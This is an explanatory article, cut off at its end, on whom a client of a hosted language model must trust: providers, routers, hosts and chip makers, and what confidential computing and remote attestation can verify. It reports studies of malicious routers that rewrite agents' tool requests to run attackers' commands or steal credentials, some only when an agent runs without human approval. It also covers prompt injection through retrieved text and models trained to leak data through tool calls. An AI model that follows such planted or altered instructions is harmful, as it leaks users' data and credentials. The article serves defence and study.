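# Trust in model providers and inference hosts, and what remote attestation can verify

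## The parties to an AI deployment and what it means to trust one

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large file of numbers that its makers set by training. Running one takes expensive processors, so most people and companies who use one rent it. They send text over a network to machines that somebody else operates and receive text back. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 security studies, calls this arrangement Model-as-a-Service.

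The client (the person, company or program that sends the requests) depends on several organisations. The model provider made the model and controls its weights. The inference host operates the machines that run the model. A router may sit between the client and the hosts, forwarding each request to one of them. The client also depends on the companies that make the chips in the hosts' machines. Any of these organisations may be dishonest, careless or hacked, and the client sees little besides the answers and the bill.

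One response to this is remote attestation, in which a machine uses a signature rooted in its hardware to prove to a distant party what software it has loaded. A client can learn a lot from it about the host's machines, but little about how the provider trained the model.

Suppose a clinic has an assistant that reads patient notes, drafts referral letters and answers questions from staff. The assistant's program runs on the clinic's own server. For each request, it gathers the relevant notes into a prompt and sends the prompt to a router, which passes it to one of several hosts. The host runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose provider has published the weights for anyone to download. The reply may be text for a doctor to read or a request to use a tool, for example to book an appointment, add a line to a record or email a patient. The clinic's program carries out these tool requests.

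### Five layers and who controls them

Zhou and colleagues divide a hosted model into five layers. The bottom layer is the model's supply chain, which consists of the training data, the weights, any customer-specific adjustments, and the libraries that load the files. Much of this comes from outsiders. One scan of Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts that ran code as soon as someone loaded them.

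The inference runtime sits above the supply and is the serving software that schedules requests and runs them on the processors. To save money, it processes requests from many customers in one batch. It also stores intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. Customers therefore share a machine's memory, and one can sometimes guess at another's prompt from how fast the machine responds. Zhou and colleagues report that auditors tested 17 commercial services in late 2024 and detected this reuse at 8 of them, including 7 that shared the stored results between users.

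The next layer is the interface, which checks the customer's account, enforces limits, returns the text and counts tokens, the word fragments by which most services bill. Customers can see what ran and what it cost only through this interface. The application layer assembles the prompt from standing instructions, the user's question, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls. The top layer is the output and whatever people or tools then do with it.

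In this scheme a single "provider" owns or licenses the model and also runs the three lower layers. That fits a company selling access to its own closed model. It fits the clinic badly, because the organisation that trained the clinic's model may never have heard of the host that runs it. With the two roles kept apart, control falls out like this:

| Layer | Provider's own service | Third-party host of open weights | Router in front of several hosts | Client's own machines |
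|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and their supply | Model provider | Model provider makes them; host chooses and loads a copy | Model provider makes them; each host loads its own copy | Model provider makes them; client chooses and loads a copy |
| Serving software | Model provider | Host | Whichever host the router picks | Client |
| Interface and billing | Model provider | Host | Router towards the client, host towards the router | Client |
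| Application that assembles the prompt | Client | Client | Client, though the router can edit the result | Client |
| Tools and outputs | Client | Client | Client, though the router can edit replies on the way back | Client |

In practice, a provider that runs its own service may rent the machines from a cloud company, which then has the host's powers over them. A client that buys its own machines removes the host and the router but still relies on whoever trained the model and whoever made the chips.

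Zhou and colleagues also draw five trust boundaries, lines between parties who have reason to distrust each other, and sort adversaries into six classes by the lines they cross:

- At the boundary between client and interface, a *query-only user* tries to coax out secrets or forbidden answers. A *customisation user*, whom the service allows to upload training data, can strip away the model's safety training.
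- Between one customer and the next, a *side-channel observer* sees no content and infers it from timing. The same class includes someone on the network who watches the sizes of encrypted packets.
- Another boundary runs inside the prompt, between the developer's instructions, the user's words and text from elsewhere. A *content injector* plants instructions in a web page or document that the application will later retrieve. Current models have no point at which to enforce this boundary, since all the text reaches them as tokens in one sequence.
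- Between customer and provider, the customer hands over data and gets back claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used. The adversary here is the *provider or intermediary*, who sees every prompt and can misreport both.
- On the supply side, a *supply-chain attacker* tampers with data, weights or libraries before they reach the host.

Several of these attacks can affect one application at the same time. Zhou and colleagues describe a service much like the clinic's. In their example, an attacker's web page inserts instructions into the prompt, and the application then sends its contents to the attacker. Another customer recovers the application's standing instructions from cache timing. Meanwhile, the intermediary switches to a cheaper model and overcounts the tokens.

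The clinic's router and host are both providers or intermediaries, which researchers have seldom studied as attackers. Of the 70 attack and measurement studies in the survey, 6 treat them as the adversary, and only 2 examine providers who misreport what they serve. These counts include the results of extra searches for such work.

### Trust as exposure

Security engineers call a component trusted, for some guarantee, if its failure or dishonesty would break that guarantee. The term describes exposure to the component rather than the good opinion that trust implies in ordinary speech. In this sense the clinic trusts its router company with patient notes, though nobody at the clinic could name anyone who works there. It does not trust its plumber with them, however honest he is, because he never has them. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) similarly defines a trusted process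 as one whose privileges would let it violate the security policy if it ran incorrectly or maliciously.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for a stated guarantee to hold. The term comes from American military computing, where the worry was classified files on shared machines. *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a report for the research organisation MITRE, defined it as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), first published in 1983, widened this to all of a computer's protection mechanisms, including hardware and firmware. It set out how to grade secure systems, and engineers still call it the Orange Book after the colour of its cover.

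The Orange Book took three requirements from a 1972 Air Force study. The mechanism that checks access must resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. A hosted model does worst on size. The Department of Defense warned that as the trusted computing base (TCB) grows, it becomes harder to be confident that it works under all circumstances. Nobody needs to trust the parts outside the TCB to maintain protection, so a smaller TCB leaves fewer parts to trust.

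Initially, the trusted computing base (TCB) for keeping the clinic's notes secret includes the clinic's program, the router's entire system, the host's operating system and serving software, the hypervisor (which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), and the underlying firmware and chips. Secrecy also depends on the people who can log in to these systems. No one could analyse all of this completely. Confidential virtual machines are meant to shorten the list by using hardware to shield their memory from the machine's operator.

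Determining whether a trusted component deserves its position takes evidence. Shirey reserves "trustworthy" for a system that warrants people's trust because someone can validate its behaviour convincingly, for instance by formal analysis or code review. The clinic's router is trusted, but the clinic doesn't know whether it is trustworthy.

Shirey records two conflicting definitions of an "untrusted" process. One is a component that cannot harm security however badly it behaves. The other is a component that nobody has examined, so one must assume it might be malicious. Readers could therefore take a brochure that calls the host untrusted as either a reassurance or a warning.

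### Four guarantees

The clinic wants its prompts kept secret, and for that it depends on everyone who handles them as plain text. Ordinary web encryption on the clinic's connection ends at the router, which decrypts each prompt, decides where to send it, and encrypts it again for the host.

A provider that lets its closed model run on somebody else's machines has to trust the operator not to copy the weights. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware it recommends, describes distrust among three parties in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. The model's owner fears that the operator will steal the weights, the operator fears that the software it hosts will attack its machines, and the data's owner fears both the model's owner and the operator.

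Putting everything inside one protected region does not remove this conflict, because it leaves the user and the model's owner exposed to each other. Ghosn, Qian and colleagues (2025) object in *Tyche* that protected hardware treats all software inside the region as trusted and everything outside it as untrusted. But the program that runs the model has to read the prompts, and the user has no reason to believe that it will keep them private. The model's owner wants the weights hidden from both the user and the cloud company.

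Correctness of answers comes in two halves. One is whether the client got the model it paid for, which Zhou and colleagues call service integrity and define exactly. Let M(x) be the distribution of complete outputs that the contracted model would produce for a prompt x under the published settings, and S(x) the distribution that the service really produces. For every prompt x in the client's workload, two conditions must hold:

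D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(x) = π(τ(x))

Here D is the distance measure set in the contract, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. The term c(x) is the amount billed, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually consumed, and π is the published price function. A host that secretly compresses the model breaks the first condition if the answers shift by more than ε. It breaks the second if it bills for more tokens than it used. The clinic can't discover either kind of cheating by reading answers one at a time.

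The other half of correctness is whether the contracted model is any good. If the provider had trained it to favour one drug company's products, a host could meet both conditions by serving it faithfully and billing honestly, and the clinic would still get bad advice. So the clinic trusts the host for one half and the provider for the other, and no check on the host's machines can replace trust in the provider.

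Discussions of trusted systems have tended to omit availability from the start. Nibaldi offered four example policies and noted that they did not specifically address denial of service. NVIDIA likewise lists availability among the things its architecture does not protect, because an operator can always refuse to schedule a workload or shut it down, which the clinic cannot prevent.

### Kinds of misbehaviour

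What the party might do also matters. An honest party follows the agreed procedure and makes no further use of what it sees. An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) party also follows the procedure, so its answers are right, but it tries to learn whatever it can from the data that passes through, like a host that answers properly but studies the clinic's notes. A malicious party may do anything, including lying, altering messages, colluding with others or, if it is a host, swapping in a cheaper model.

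Zhou and colleagues point out that much of the cryptography for private inference assumes the provider is merely curious. Such cryptography may give no protection against a malicious provider. One of the systems they describe, PUMA, was the first to be tried on a model with 7 billion parameters. It needed about five minutes per token, and its guarantee assumes three parties who all follow the protocol.

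Engineers of distributed systems classify failures by what the other computers observe, regardless of motive. In a crash failure, a component stops responding. In a Byzantine failure, it may give wrong or misleading answers, and may give different answers to different computers. A processor that corrupts numbers by accident therefore has a Byzantine failure, while a malicious host that deliberately goes silent has a crash failure.

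The usual defence against Byzantine failures is to ask several machines and compare their answers. If at most f machines answer wrongly and the rest agree, 2f + 1 answers are enough to give the right one a majority, so tolerating one faulty host takes three hosts. Language models make this harder, since two correct runs of the same model often differ in wording. If the clinic used this defence, three companies would also hold the patient's note instead of one. *Schneider on Security* points out that these methods aim at correct and timely outputs and typically ignore confidentiality, and that every extra copy gives an attacker another opportunity. The methods also assume that one machine's failure is unlikely to affect the next, which looks doubtful when all three hosts have downloaded the same weights and may well run the same serving software.

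So "the router is untrusted" is an incomplete claim. Suppose the clinic encrypts each note so that only the host can read it. A curious router can no longer read the text, so the clinic doesn't have to trust it to keep the note confidential. The router can still drop the request, and if nothing ties the reply to the host, a malicious router can also make up an answer. The underlying principle, which the Department of Defense stated in 1985, is that a system is secure only with respect to some specific policy. A usable claim about trust has to specify who is relying on whom, for what guarantee, and what behavior the guarantee should hold against.

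The model provider could train the model to leak the clinic's notes even though the provider never receives them. The model is a file of numbers and cannot send anything itself, but the clinic's program acts on its tool requests. Such a model could put a diagnosis into an email to the wrong address, even if an honest host ran it exactly as published.

With only ordinary web encryption, the clinic depends on the following parties. The clinic's model is open, so the weights column shows whom the provider would have to trust if the weights were closed.

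| Party | Secrecy of prompts | Secrecy of weights, if closed | Correctness of answers and actions | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own staff, program and server | Trusted: they assemble the notes | Hardly: they can only query the model | Trusted: they write the instructions and carry out tool requests | Trusted |
| Router | Trusted, even if only curious: reads plain text | Hardly: handles only prompts and replies | Trusted: can alter text in both directions or pick a worse host | Trusted: can drop requests |
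| Inference host | Trusted, even if only curious: reads plain text | Trusted: holds a copy | Trusted: can swap the model or change its answers | Trusted, unless the router turns to another host |
| Model provider | Trusted as far as tool requests and file-loading code could leak notes | Holds the original | Trusted: training shapes what the model answers | Not trusted: the host has its own copy |
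| Makers of chips and firmware | Trusted: a flaw can expose memory | Trusted, for the same reason | Trusted: a flaw can corrupt results | Trusted |
| Other customers of the host | Trusted where the host shares stored results between users | Hardly: they can only query the model | Not normally | Trusted: they can overload the service |
| Authors of outside text that enters a prompt | Trusted: planted instructions can cause a leak through tools | Not trusted: they hold no copy | Trusted: planted instructions can change answers and actions | Partly: planted text can make some models run far longer |

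## What a dishonest host or router can do to requests and answers

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, doesn't hide the clinic's prompts from its router, because the clinic has configured the router as the endpoint of the connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes running routers inside protected hardware, notes that the router therefore holds the full text of each exchange while it handles the request, and that routers work this way by design. The host also has the plain text.

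That text often includes credentials. The clinic's assistant is an agent, a program that calls a model in a loop and carries out the tool requests that come back. Agents send files, settings and the results of earlier tool calls, any of which can contain a password or an access key. If the login for the clinic's appointment system ends up in a prompt, the router and the host both have it.

There may also be more than one router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a developer who buys access from a reseller, which buys from an aggregator, which goes through a larger router to reach the model's host. The developer picked the reseller and can't see anyone behind it. Stricter use of TLS doesn't help, because a client that insists on one particular certificate can confirm that it has reached the router it chose, but not what the router does with the text.

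### Which harms a client could notice

Copying a prompt leaves no trace in the answer, so the client can't tell whether a host or router has kept its text. The most the client can do is plant a credential that has no legitimate use and watch for someone to try it. This detects copying only if someone uses the credential, so it would miss a host that only studied the patient notes it copied.

An altered answer is nearly as hard to detect. A router or host could change a dose in a referral letter, and the clinic would have no original to compare it with. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no model provider enforces a cryptographic check that a response has reached the client unchanged. A doctor who knows the drug might notice the wrong dose, but she would probably blame the model, since models also make such mistakes.

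An altered tool request can do harm before anyone reads it. The clinic's program might receive a correctly formatted request to email a patient, but with someone else's address in it. The program can catch this only if the request breaks a rule it already has, such as a list of permitted addresses. Similarly, a client that has switched tools off can refuse to run any tool request it receives. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and sent some requests with tools explicitly switched off. Four routers returned tool requests anyway, though none did when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

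A client can rarely detect a cheaper model from one answer, but it can compare many answers statistically with those of the genuine model. Using this method, Wu and colleagues found that 9 of the 20 routers behaved differently from the official service for at least one of the two models. This doesn't prove that the routers had swapped the model, because changed settings, extra instructions or stored answers can have the same effect.

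A router or host can also add hidden instructions to the prompt, such as telling the clinic's model to recommend a particular pharmacy. The client never sees the final prompt, though it may be charged for it. When Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to the routers and to the official services, five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official services did. Either someone had added many pages of text or the count was false, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Added text isn't always dishonest, since some services disclose that they add their own instructions.

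Overstated usage is the easiest harm to check, at least for the prompt, because the client knows what it sent. The output is harder to check because many models produce reasoning that is billed but not displayed. Comparing the bill with the price list isn't enough. Wu and colleagues could see their account balance at six services, and all six charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they had reported, including one that had reported the unexplained extra tokens. The operator's own records wouldn't be reliable evidence either, because whoever runs the router makes the routing decisions and also controls the logs of them (Wang and Tian, 2026, *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*).

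### The test of 428 routers

To find out how often routers do such things, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify. They also collected 400 free ones from public communities.

Crosley, who worked from the paper's full text, describes the test. The researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it, inside a sandbox (an isolated machine where nothing could do real damage). The agent worked on randomly selected tasks that required running commands, installing packages and editing files. The researchers let it carry out every tool request that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate analysis agent then reviewed anything suspicious. They counted a router as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool request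 so that the agent would run the attacker's command or install the attacker's software.

Nine routers did this, one paid and eight free. Credential theft was more common. The researchers had let the routers see working credentials for Amazon's cloud service, and someone later used the ones exposed to 17 of the free routers. One free router also emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet, which held less than $50.

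Two of the nine misbehaving routers hid what they were doing. One behaved properly for the first 50 requests. The other injected code only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. A buyer who tested either router with ten requests would have found nothing wrong. Other routers may have had triggers that the researchers never hit, so nine is the minimum number that misbehaved.

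The sample of paid routers is too small to show that they are safer than free ones. The injection rate was slightly higher among paid routers (1 of 28) than among free ones (8 of 400). No paid router used the planted cloud credentials, but if paid routers did so as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would include no such router about three times in ten.

A router can also expose its customers even when its operator means no harm. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy routers. According to Crosley, other operators began sending their own customers' traffic through the decoys, which handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. These customers had chosen a different router and could not see that their requests were passing through a decoy.

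Wu and colleagues, by contrast, screened 3,332 responses to coding and setup questions from their 20 routers and found no confirmed cases of injected content. The two results are compatible, because if 2% of routers inject code, a sample of 20 will include none of them about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also sent only single, harmless requests and executed nothing, which might not trigger a router that injects code only when it detects an agent with tools and credentials.

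### What the client's own defences caught

Liu and colleagues built a malicious router to test agents and defences against it. Crosley reports that they ran it against four agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and that none checked whether a response had changed on the way. Nearly all the altered tool requests arrived in a form the programs would accept. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped an altered command from running.

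Researchers tried three defences that a client can use on its own. A gate refuses any command to download from a site or install a package that isn't on the client's approved list. Anomaly screening scores each tool request for suspicious features and flags the most suspicious ones. A log keeps a copy of every request and response. The figures come from Crosley's account and may not hold for real traffic, because the researchers generated the test data themselves.

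| Defence | Attacker's command put in directly | Lookalike package swapped in | Attack that waits for a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Blocked 100% | Blocked 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | Flagged 89.0% | Flagged 50.0% | Flagged 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Log | Recorded, not stopped | Recorded, not stopped | Recorded, not stopped | None |

The gate works very well against attackers who don't know about it, but in a further test, an attacker who used only sources on the approved list got past it every time. Crosley also noticed that the paper describes the gate in two ways. In one passage it checks only the site, which would let through a lookalike package from an approved site. The gate that scored 100% also checked the package name, so a client that copies it needs a list of approved sites and a list of approved package names.

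Screening does worse when the client tolerates few false alarms. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the direct attacks and almost none of the lookalike packages. After an incident, the log can show which sessions and credentials went through the bad router, but it doesn't stop attacks. None of the three defenses prevents the router from copying requests, because it has already read the request by the time a response comes back.

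Liu and colleagues would prefer that the model provider sign each response, including any tool requests, so that the client can check the signature before acting. They know of no major provider that does this. Signing would work well for a company that runs its own model behind somebody else's router. It would help the clinic less, because its provider published the weights and has no part in answering. The host would have to sign instead, and its signature would reveal a router's edits but not changes the host had made itself.

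### Services that sell one model under another's name

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined resellers that they call shadow APIs. These resellers use their own credentials to sell access to closed models such as GPT-5, bypass the provider's regional restrictions, and don't disclose where they send requests. The researchers searched the published code of papers from two 2024 AI conferences and found that 21 of the 92 projects that used a language model over a network used at least one such reseller. They then traced the same web addresses through other public code and identified a total of 17 resellers and 187 papers that used them.

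Between September and December 2025, researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, 24 cases in all. They put the same benchmark questions to the resellers and the official services, and used a fingerprinting tool that compares a service's answers to set questions with those of known models. In 11 cases, the tool identified a different model from the one advertised. In another 3, it identified the right model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. One reseller charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini but returned answers that looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

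In four of the 11 cases, the fingerprint pointed to a newer or larger model than the one advertised, so the label was false but the swap would hardly have saved the reseller money. In tests on six services that the researchers set up themselves, the tool wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time.

At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics exam. This is hard to believe because Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, scored 3% on that exam. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the resellers may have used the small model for only some requests.

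The worst drop in quality came from a model that passed the fingerprint test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but turned off or shortened its step-by-step reasoning to save money. This could harm a clinic more than many outright model swaps would, and checking the model's identity wouldn't reveal it.

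It is unclear whether a higher price buys a more faithful service. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy, but 24 cases are too few to rule one out. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 7 of the 10 routers that charged less than the official price behaved differently from the official service, compared with 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. This suggests that very cheap access deserves suspicion, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

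### Reasons to trust a host all the same

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers can use the cryptographic and hardware protections against a provider only if the operator offers them. If it doesn't, a customer can run the model itself, do without it, or rely on the operator's reputation and promises. Relying on reputation and promises is often reasonable, but the two differ greatly in what they give the customer once something has gone wrong.

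A well-known host risks losing customers, which discourages harms that are likely to be discovered, such as overbilling everyone. This risk discourages secret copying much less, because the copying may never be discovered. After a breach, the host may be keen to make amends to protect its reputation, but that reputation doesn't entitle the client to anything.

A contract can oblige the host to report a breach, delete data and pay compensation, and a court can enforce it if the host is a real company in a country where the client can sue. But compensation can't undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis. The client also has to prove that the host broke the contract, often from records that the host keeps. Outside measurements may not be enough. Wu and colleagues warn that a difference from the official service does not by itself establish a breach of terms. The clinic would have a stronger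 case if its contract named the exact model and settings and required the host to disclose any text it adds.

An auditor can look at things the client never sees, such as who can log in to the servers and whether the host really deletes old prompts. This is good evidence about the period of the audit, but the host can change its serving software the next day. After a breach, the audit report helps establish what protections the host had and may help show negligence, but it doesn't compensate anyone. The audit also may not have checked whether the service delivers the contracted model and an honest token count. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found none that covers this from the customer's side.

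Retention terms limit what a later intruder can read. If a host deletes each prompt after answering, someone who breaks in next month won't find this month's prompts, though he can read new ones as they arrive. The terms have to cover everyone who handles the text. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) cautions that the final host's promise not to keep prompts doesn't extend to a router's own logs. The paper's example is OpenRouter, which routes requests to many hosts. OpenRouter says it keeps prompts and responses only if customers opt in, but it does keep metadata about requests, which can reveal sensitive topics. Customers can also exclude hosts that train on their inputs, or require hosts that keep nothing. The researchers did not test whether the hosts comply, and an ordinary client can't test this either.

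Clients can hold an operator accountable only if they know who it is. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found, 15 belonged to individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and only one had a valid company registration. Four of the 17 have since closed. A client of an unidentified operator has nobody to sue, no auditor's report to read and no reason to believe promises about data retention. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again under another name.

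The failure rates in these studies therefore shouldn't be applied to established hosts, which the researchers mostly didn't test. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out documented services such as OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. Liu and colleagues took their routers mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and did not study corporate or invitation-only routers. Wu and colleagues' 20 routers fall between these informal sellers and the established hosts. Each had its own website, public prices and payment by card or PayPal, but nearly half still differed from the official service. The studies also don't show that established hosts are trustworthy. Well-run companies can be careless too, as when commercial services shared stored results between users.

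An honest operator can lose control of its machines, too. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, open-source software that companies use to run their own routers. Crosley reports that the attackers could then have rewritten any tool request passing through. In August LiteLLM's developers disclosed a separate flaw, already fixed, that let anyone with an account make the router send its provider credentials to an address of their choice. If the clinic ran its own router to avoid depending on strangers, it would have to install such fixes itself.

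## How protected processors take the host out of the trusted computing base

Contracts and audits give the host reasons not to read the clinic's notes, but on an ordinary server the operating system, hypervisor and administrators can still read everything in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor designed so that the machine's operating system and administrators can't read or change the region's memory.

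Intel's older design, SGX, protected one program at a time, and developers found it hard to adapt their software to it. Newer processors can protect a confidential virtual machine, which contains a whole operating system and its programs, so existing software runs without changes. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, so the protection has to cover those too. NVIDIA sold the first GPUs with a confidential mode in its Hopper generation and kept it in the next, Blackwell.

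### The path of one request

Suppose the clinic uses remote attestation to check what software is running in a confidential virtual machine, then encrypts a patient's note so that only that software can decrypt it. The host's network equipment carries the encrypted note to the virtual machine, which copies it into its private memory and decrypts it there.

Whenever the processor writes the note to the server's memory chips, a circuit in the processor encrypts it. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent study of NVIDIA's confidential mode (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). The hypervisor doesn't have this key, so it can't recover the note from memory.

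Encryption alone wouldn't stop a malicious hypervisor from damaging data it can't read. A hypervisor allocates memory in blocks called pages. It could put back an old copy of a page or swap two pages, leaving the virtual machine with the wrong data. The processor therefore tracks which pages belong to which virtual machine and prevents the hypervisor from changing them. The virtual machine also has to accept each private page before using it.

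The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory either. At startup, NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret and derive encryption keys from it. To send the note to the GPU, the driver encrypts it and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can see. The GPU fetches the encrypted note, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that both sides count the messages, so the check also fails if someone resends an old one.

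The note is plain text in the GPU's protected memory because the GPU has to compute on it. A firewall keeps the host out. Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall on an H100, a Hopper GPU, by trying to read its control registers from the host. Normally, about 8% of the addresses returned data. In confidential mode, only 1,042 addresses (0.02%) did. NVIDIA hasn't documented what all of these contain, and the researchers want NVIDIA to explain why the host needs them.

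A large model may need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's NVLink connection. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt this traffic. The GPU encrypts the model's answer and returns it to the virtual machine through a bounce buffer. The virtual machine decrypts the answer and encrypts it again for the clinic.

The host can still see that the GPU is working. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves the data that tracks the command queue readable in ordinary memory. A malicious host could use this data to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to make it skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA. They couldn't assess the path applications use to run their own calculations, because NVIDIA hasn't published the code for it.

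### Where the designs differ

AMD and Intel offer the clinic much the same protection and differ mainly in how they enforce it. AMD's processor looks up the owner of each memory page in a table. Intel relies more on the TDX module, a program it writes and signs, which runs between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. Neither design protects data once it leaves the processor for another device, so the GPU needs its own confidential mode.

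| Technology | What it protects | What enforces the protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Memory and processor state of a virtual machine | AMD's processor and firmware | Data sent to other devices, unless software encrypts it |
| Intel TDX | Memory and processor state of a virtual machine | Intel's processor and the TDX module | Data sent to other devices, unless software encrypts it |
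| NVIDIA Hopper | GPU memory and the link between CPU and GPU | The GPU and its firmware | Traffic between GPUs, when a virtual machine uses all eight |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | GPU memory, the link between CPU and GPU, and traffic between GPUs | The GPU and its firmware | The host's software for managing the links between GPUs |

On Hopper servers, a virtual machine that needs several GPUs gets all eight, along with the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption in this mode, called Protected PCIe, to improve performance. No other customer shares the links, but a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the traffic. The reply adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to get.

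Blackwell can also avoid bounce buffers if the processor supports a newer standard, TDISP, which lets the GPU read and write the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link. NVIDIA described this option in 2025, but it wasn't available on the Blackwell systems researchers tested in mid-2026.

### What the client still has to trust

Protected processors remove the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators from the trusted computing base. The Linux kernel's developers treat this as a way to shrink the trusted base and don't assume that the host is malicious. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao explain that the host's software is large and offers many places to attack.

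Removing the host still leaves a large trusted computing base. For TDX, Intel counts its own platform, the TDX module and all the software inside the virtual machine. That software includes an entire Linux kernel, the GPU driver and the program that serves the model. The trusted base also contains NVIDIA's GPU and its firmware, most of which is closed-source.

The operating system inside the virtual machine is also harder to secure than usual, because it depends on hardware that a potential attacker controls. Reshetova and Bilbao warn that a misbehaving host could supply the wrong time, random numbers it can predict, or malformed data that exploits a bug in the kernel. The host also loads the virtual machine's first software, so the client has no reason to believe it is the right software until attestation confirms it.

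Administrators can regain access through ordinary management tools. Many hosts use Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can run a standard command that opens a session inside the confidential virtual machine, with the powers of its most privileged user. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the session runs inside the virtual machine. Their system releases keys only to a particular application after checking it, and disables the kernel's functions for copying out a program's memory. A host could also turn off remote sessions, but the clinic would need evidence that it had.

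The table compares what the clinic has to trust to keep its prompts secret, assuming it encrypts them so that no router can read them.

| Component or party | Ordinary hosted service | Confidential virtual machine with GPU | Client's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of the CPU and GPU, and their firmware | Trusted | Trusted, including to keep the host out | Trusted |
| Host's operating system and hypervisor | Trusted | Not trusted | Absent |
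| Host's administrators | Trusted | Not trusted, unless they can log in to the virtual machine | Absent |
| Operating system and GPU driver that the model runs on | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted, and the client maintains them |
| Serving software | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted, and the client chooses it |
| Software that manages links between GPUs | Trusted | Trusted on a shared Blackwell server when the client uses several GPUs | Trusted, and the client runs it |
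| Whoever checks attestation evidence and releases keys | Not needed | Trusted | Not needed |
| People who can touch the machine | Trusted | Trusted not to attempt sophisticated attacks | The client's own staff and visitors |
| Model provider | Trusted as far as tool requests and file-loading code could leak notes | Trusted to the same extent | Trusted to the same extent |

With its own server, the clinic would have to trust the fewest outside parties, but it would depend on its own staff to secure the server. A confidential virtual machine removes most of the host's powers without requiring the clinic to buy GPUs, but the clinic then relies more on the chip makers and on whoever checks the attestation evidence.

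### Groups of GPUs on a shared server

A host can divide an eight-GPU Blackwell server into groups of one, two or four GPUs and rent them to different customers. The host runs a program called Fabric Manager, which sets up the switches between the GPUs before a customer's virtual machine starts. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026), who work for the confidential-computing vendor Phala, tested this arrangement on a server with B300 GPUs, a recent Blackwell model.

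In the test, two customers ran at the same time with two GPUs each, and each customer's virtual machine could see only its own GPUs. Each virtual machine could verify the evidence for its processor and GPUs and check that the links were healthy, but it couldn't tie the Fabric Manager program or its settings to any attestation evidence. It also couldn't verify the switches' routing tables, which determine where traffic between GPUs can go.

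Some of the host's software therefore stays in the trusted base when a model is spread over several GPUs. Yin and Wang don't demonstrate an attack, and NVLink encryption should limit what misrouted traffic would reveal. They suggest that the host sign the routing settings and run Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that customers can check. Until hosts do this, the clinic could avoid the problem by choosing a model that fits on one GPU. NVIDIA says attestation on Hopper does cover the switches' configuration, but traffic between Hopper GPUs is unencrypted.

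### Limits that the vendors publish

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* and Reshetova and Bilbao both leave denial of service out of scope, so the host can still shut down the clinic's assistant.

NVIDIA also lists several ways in which data can leak even when the hardware works as intended:

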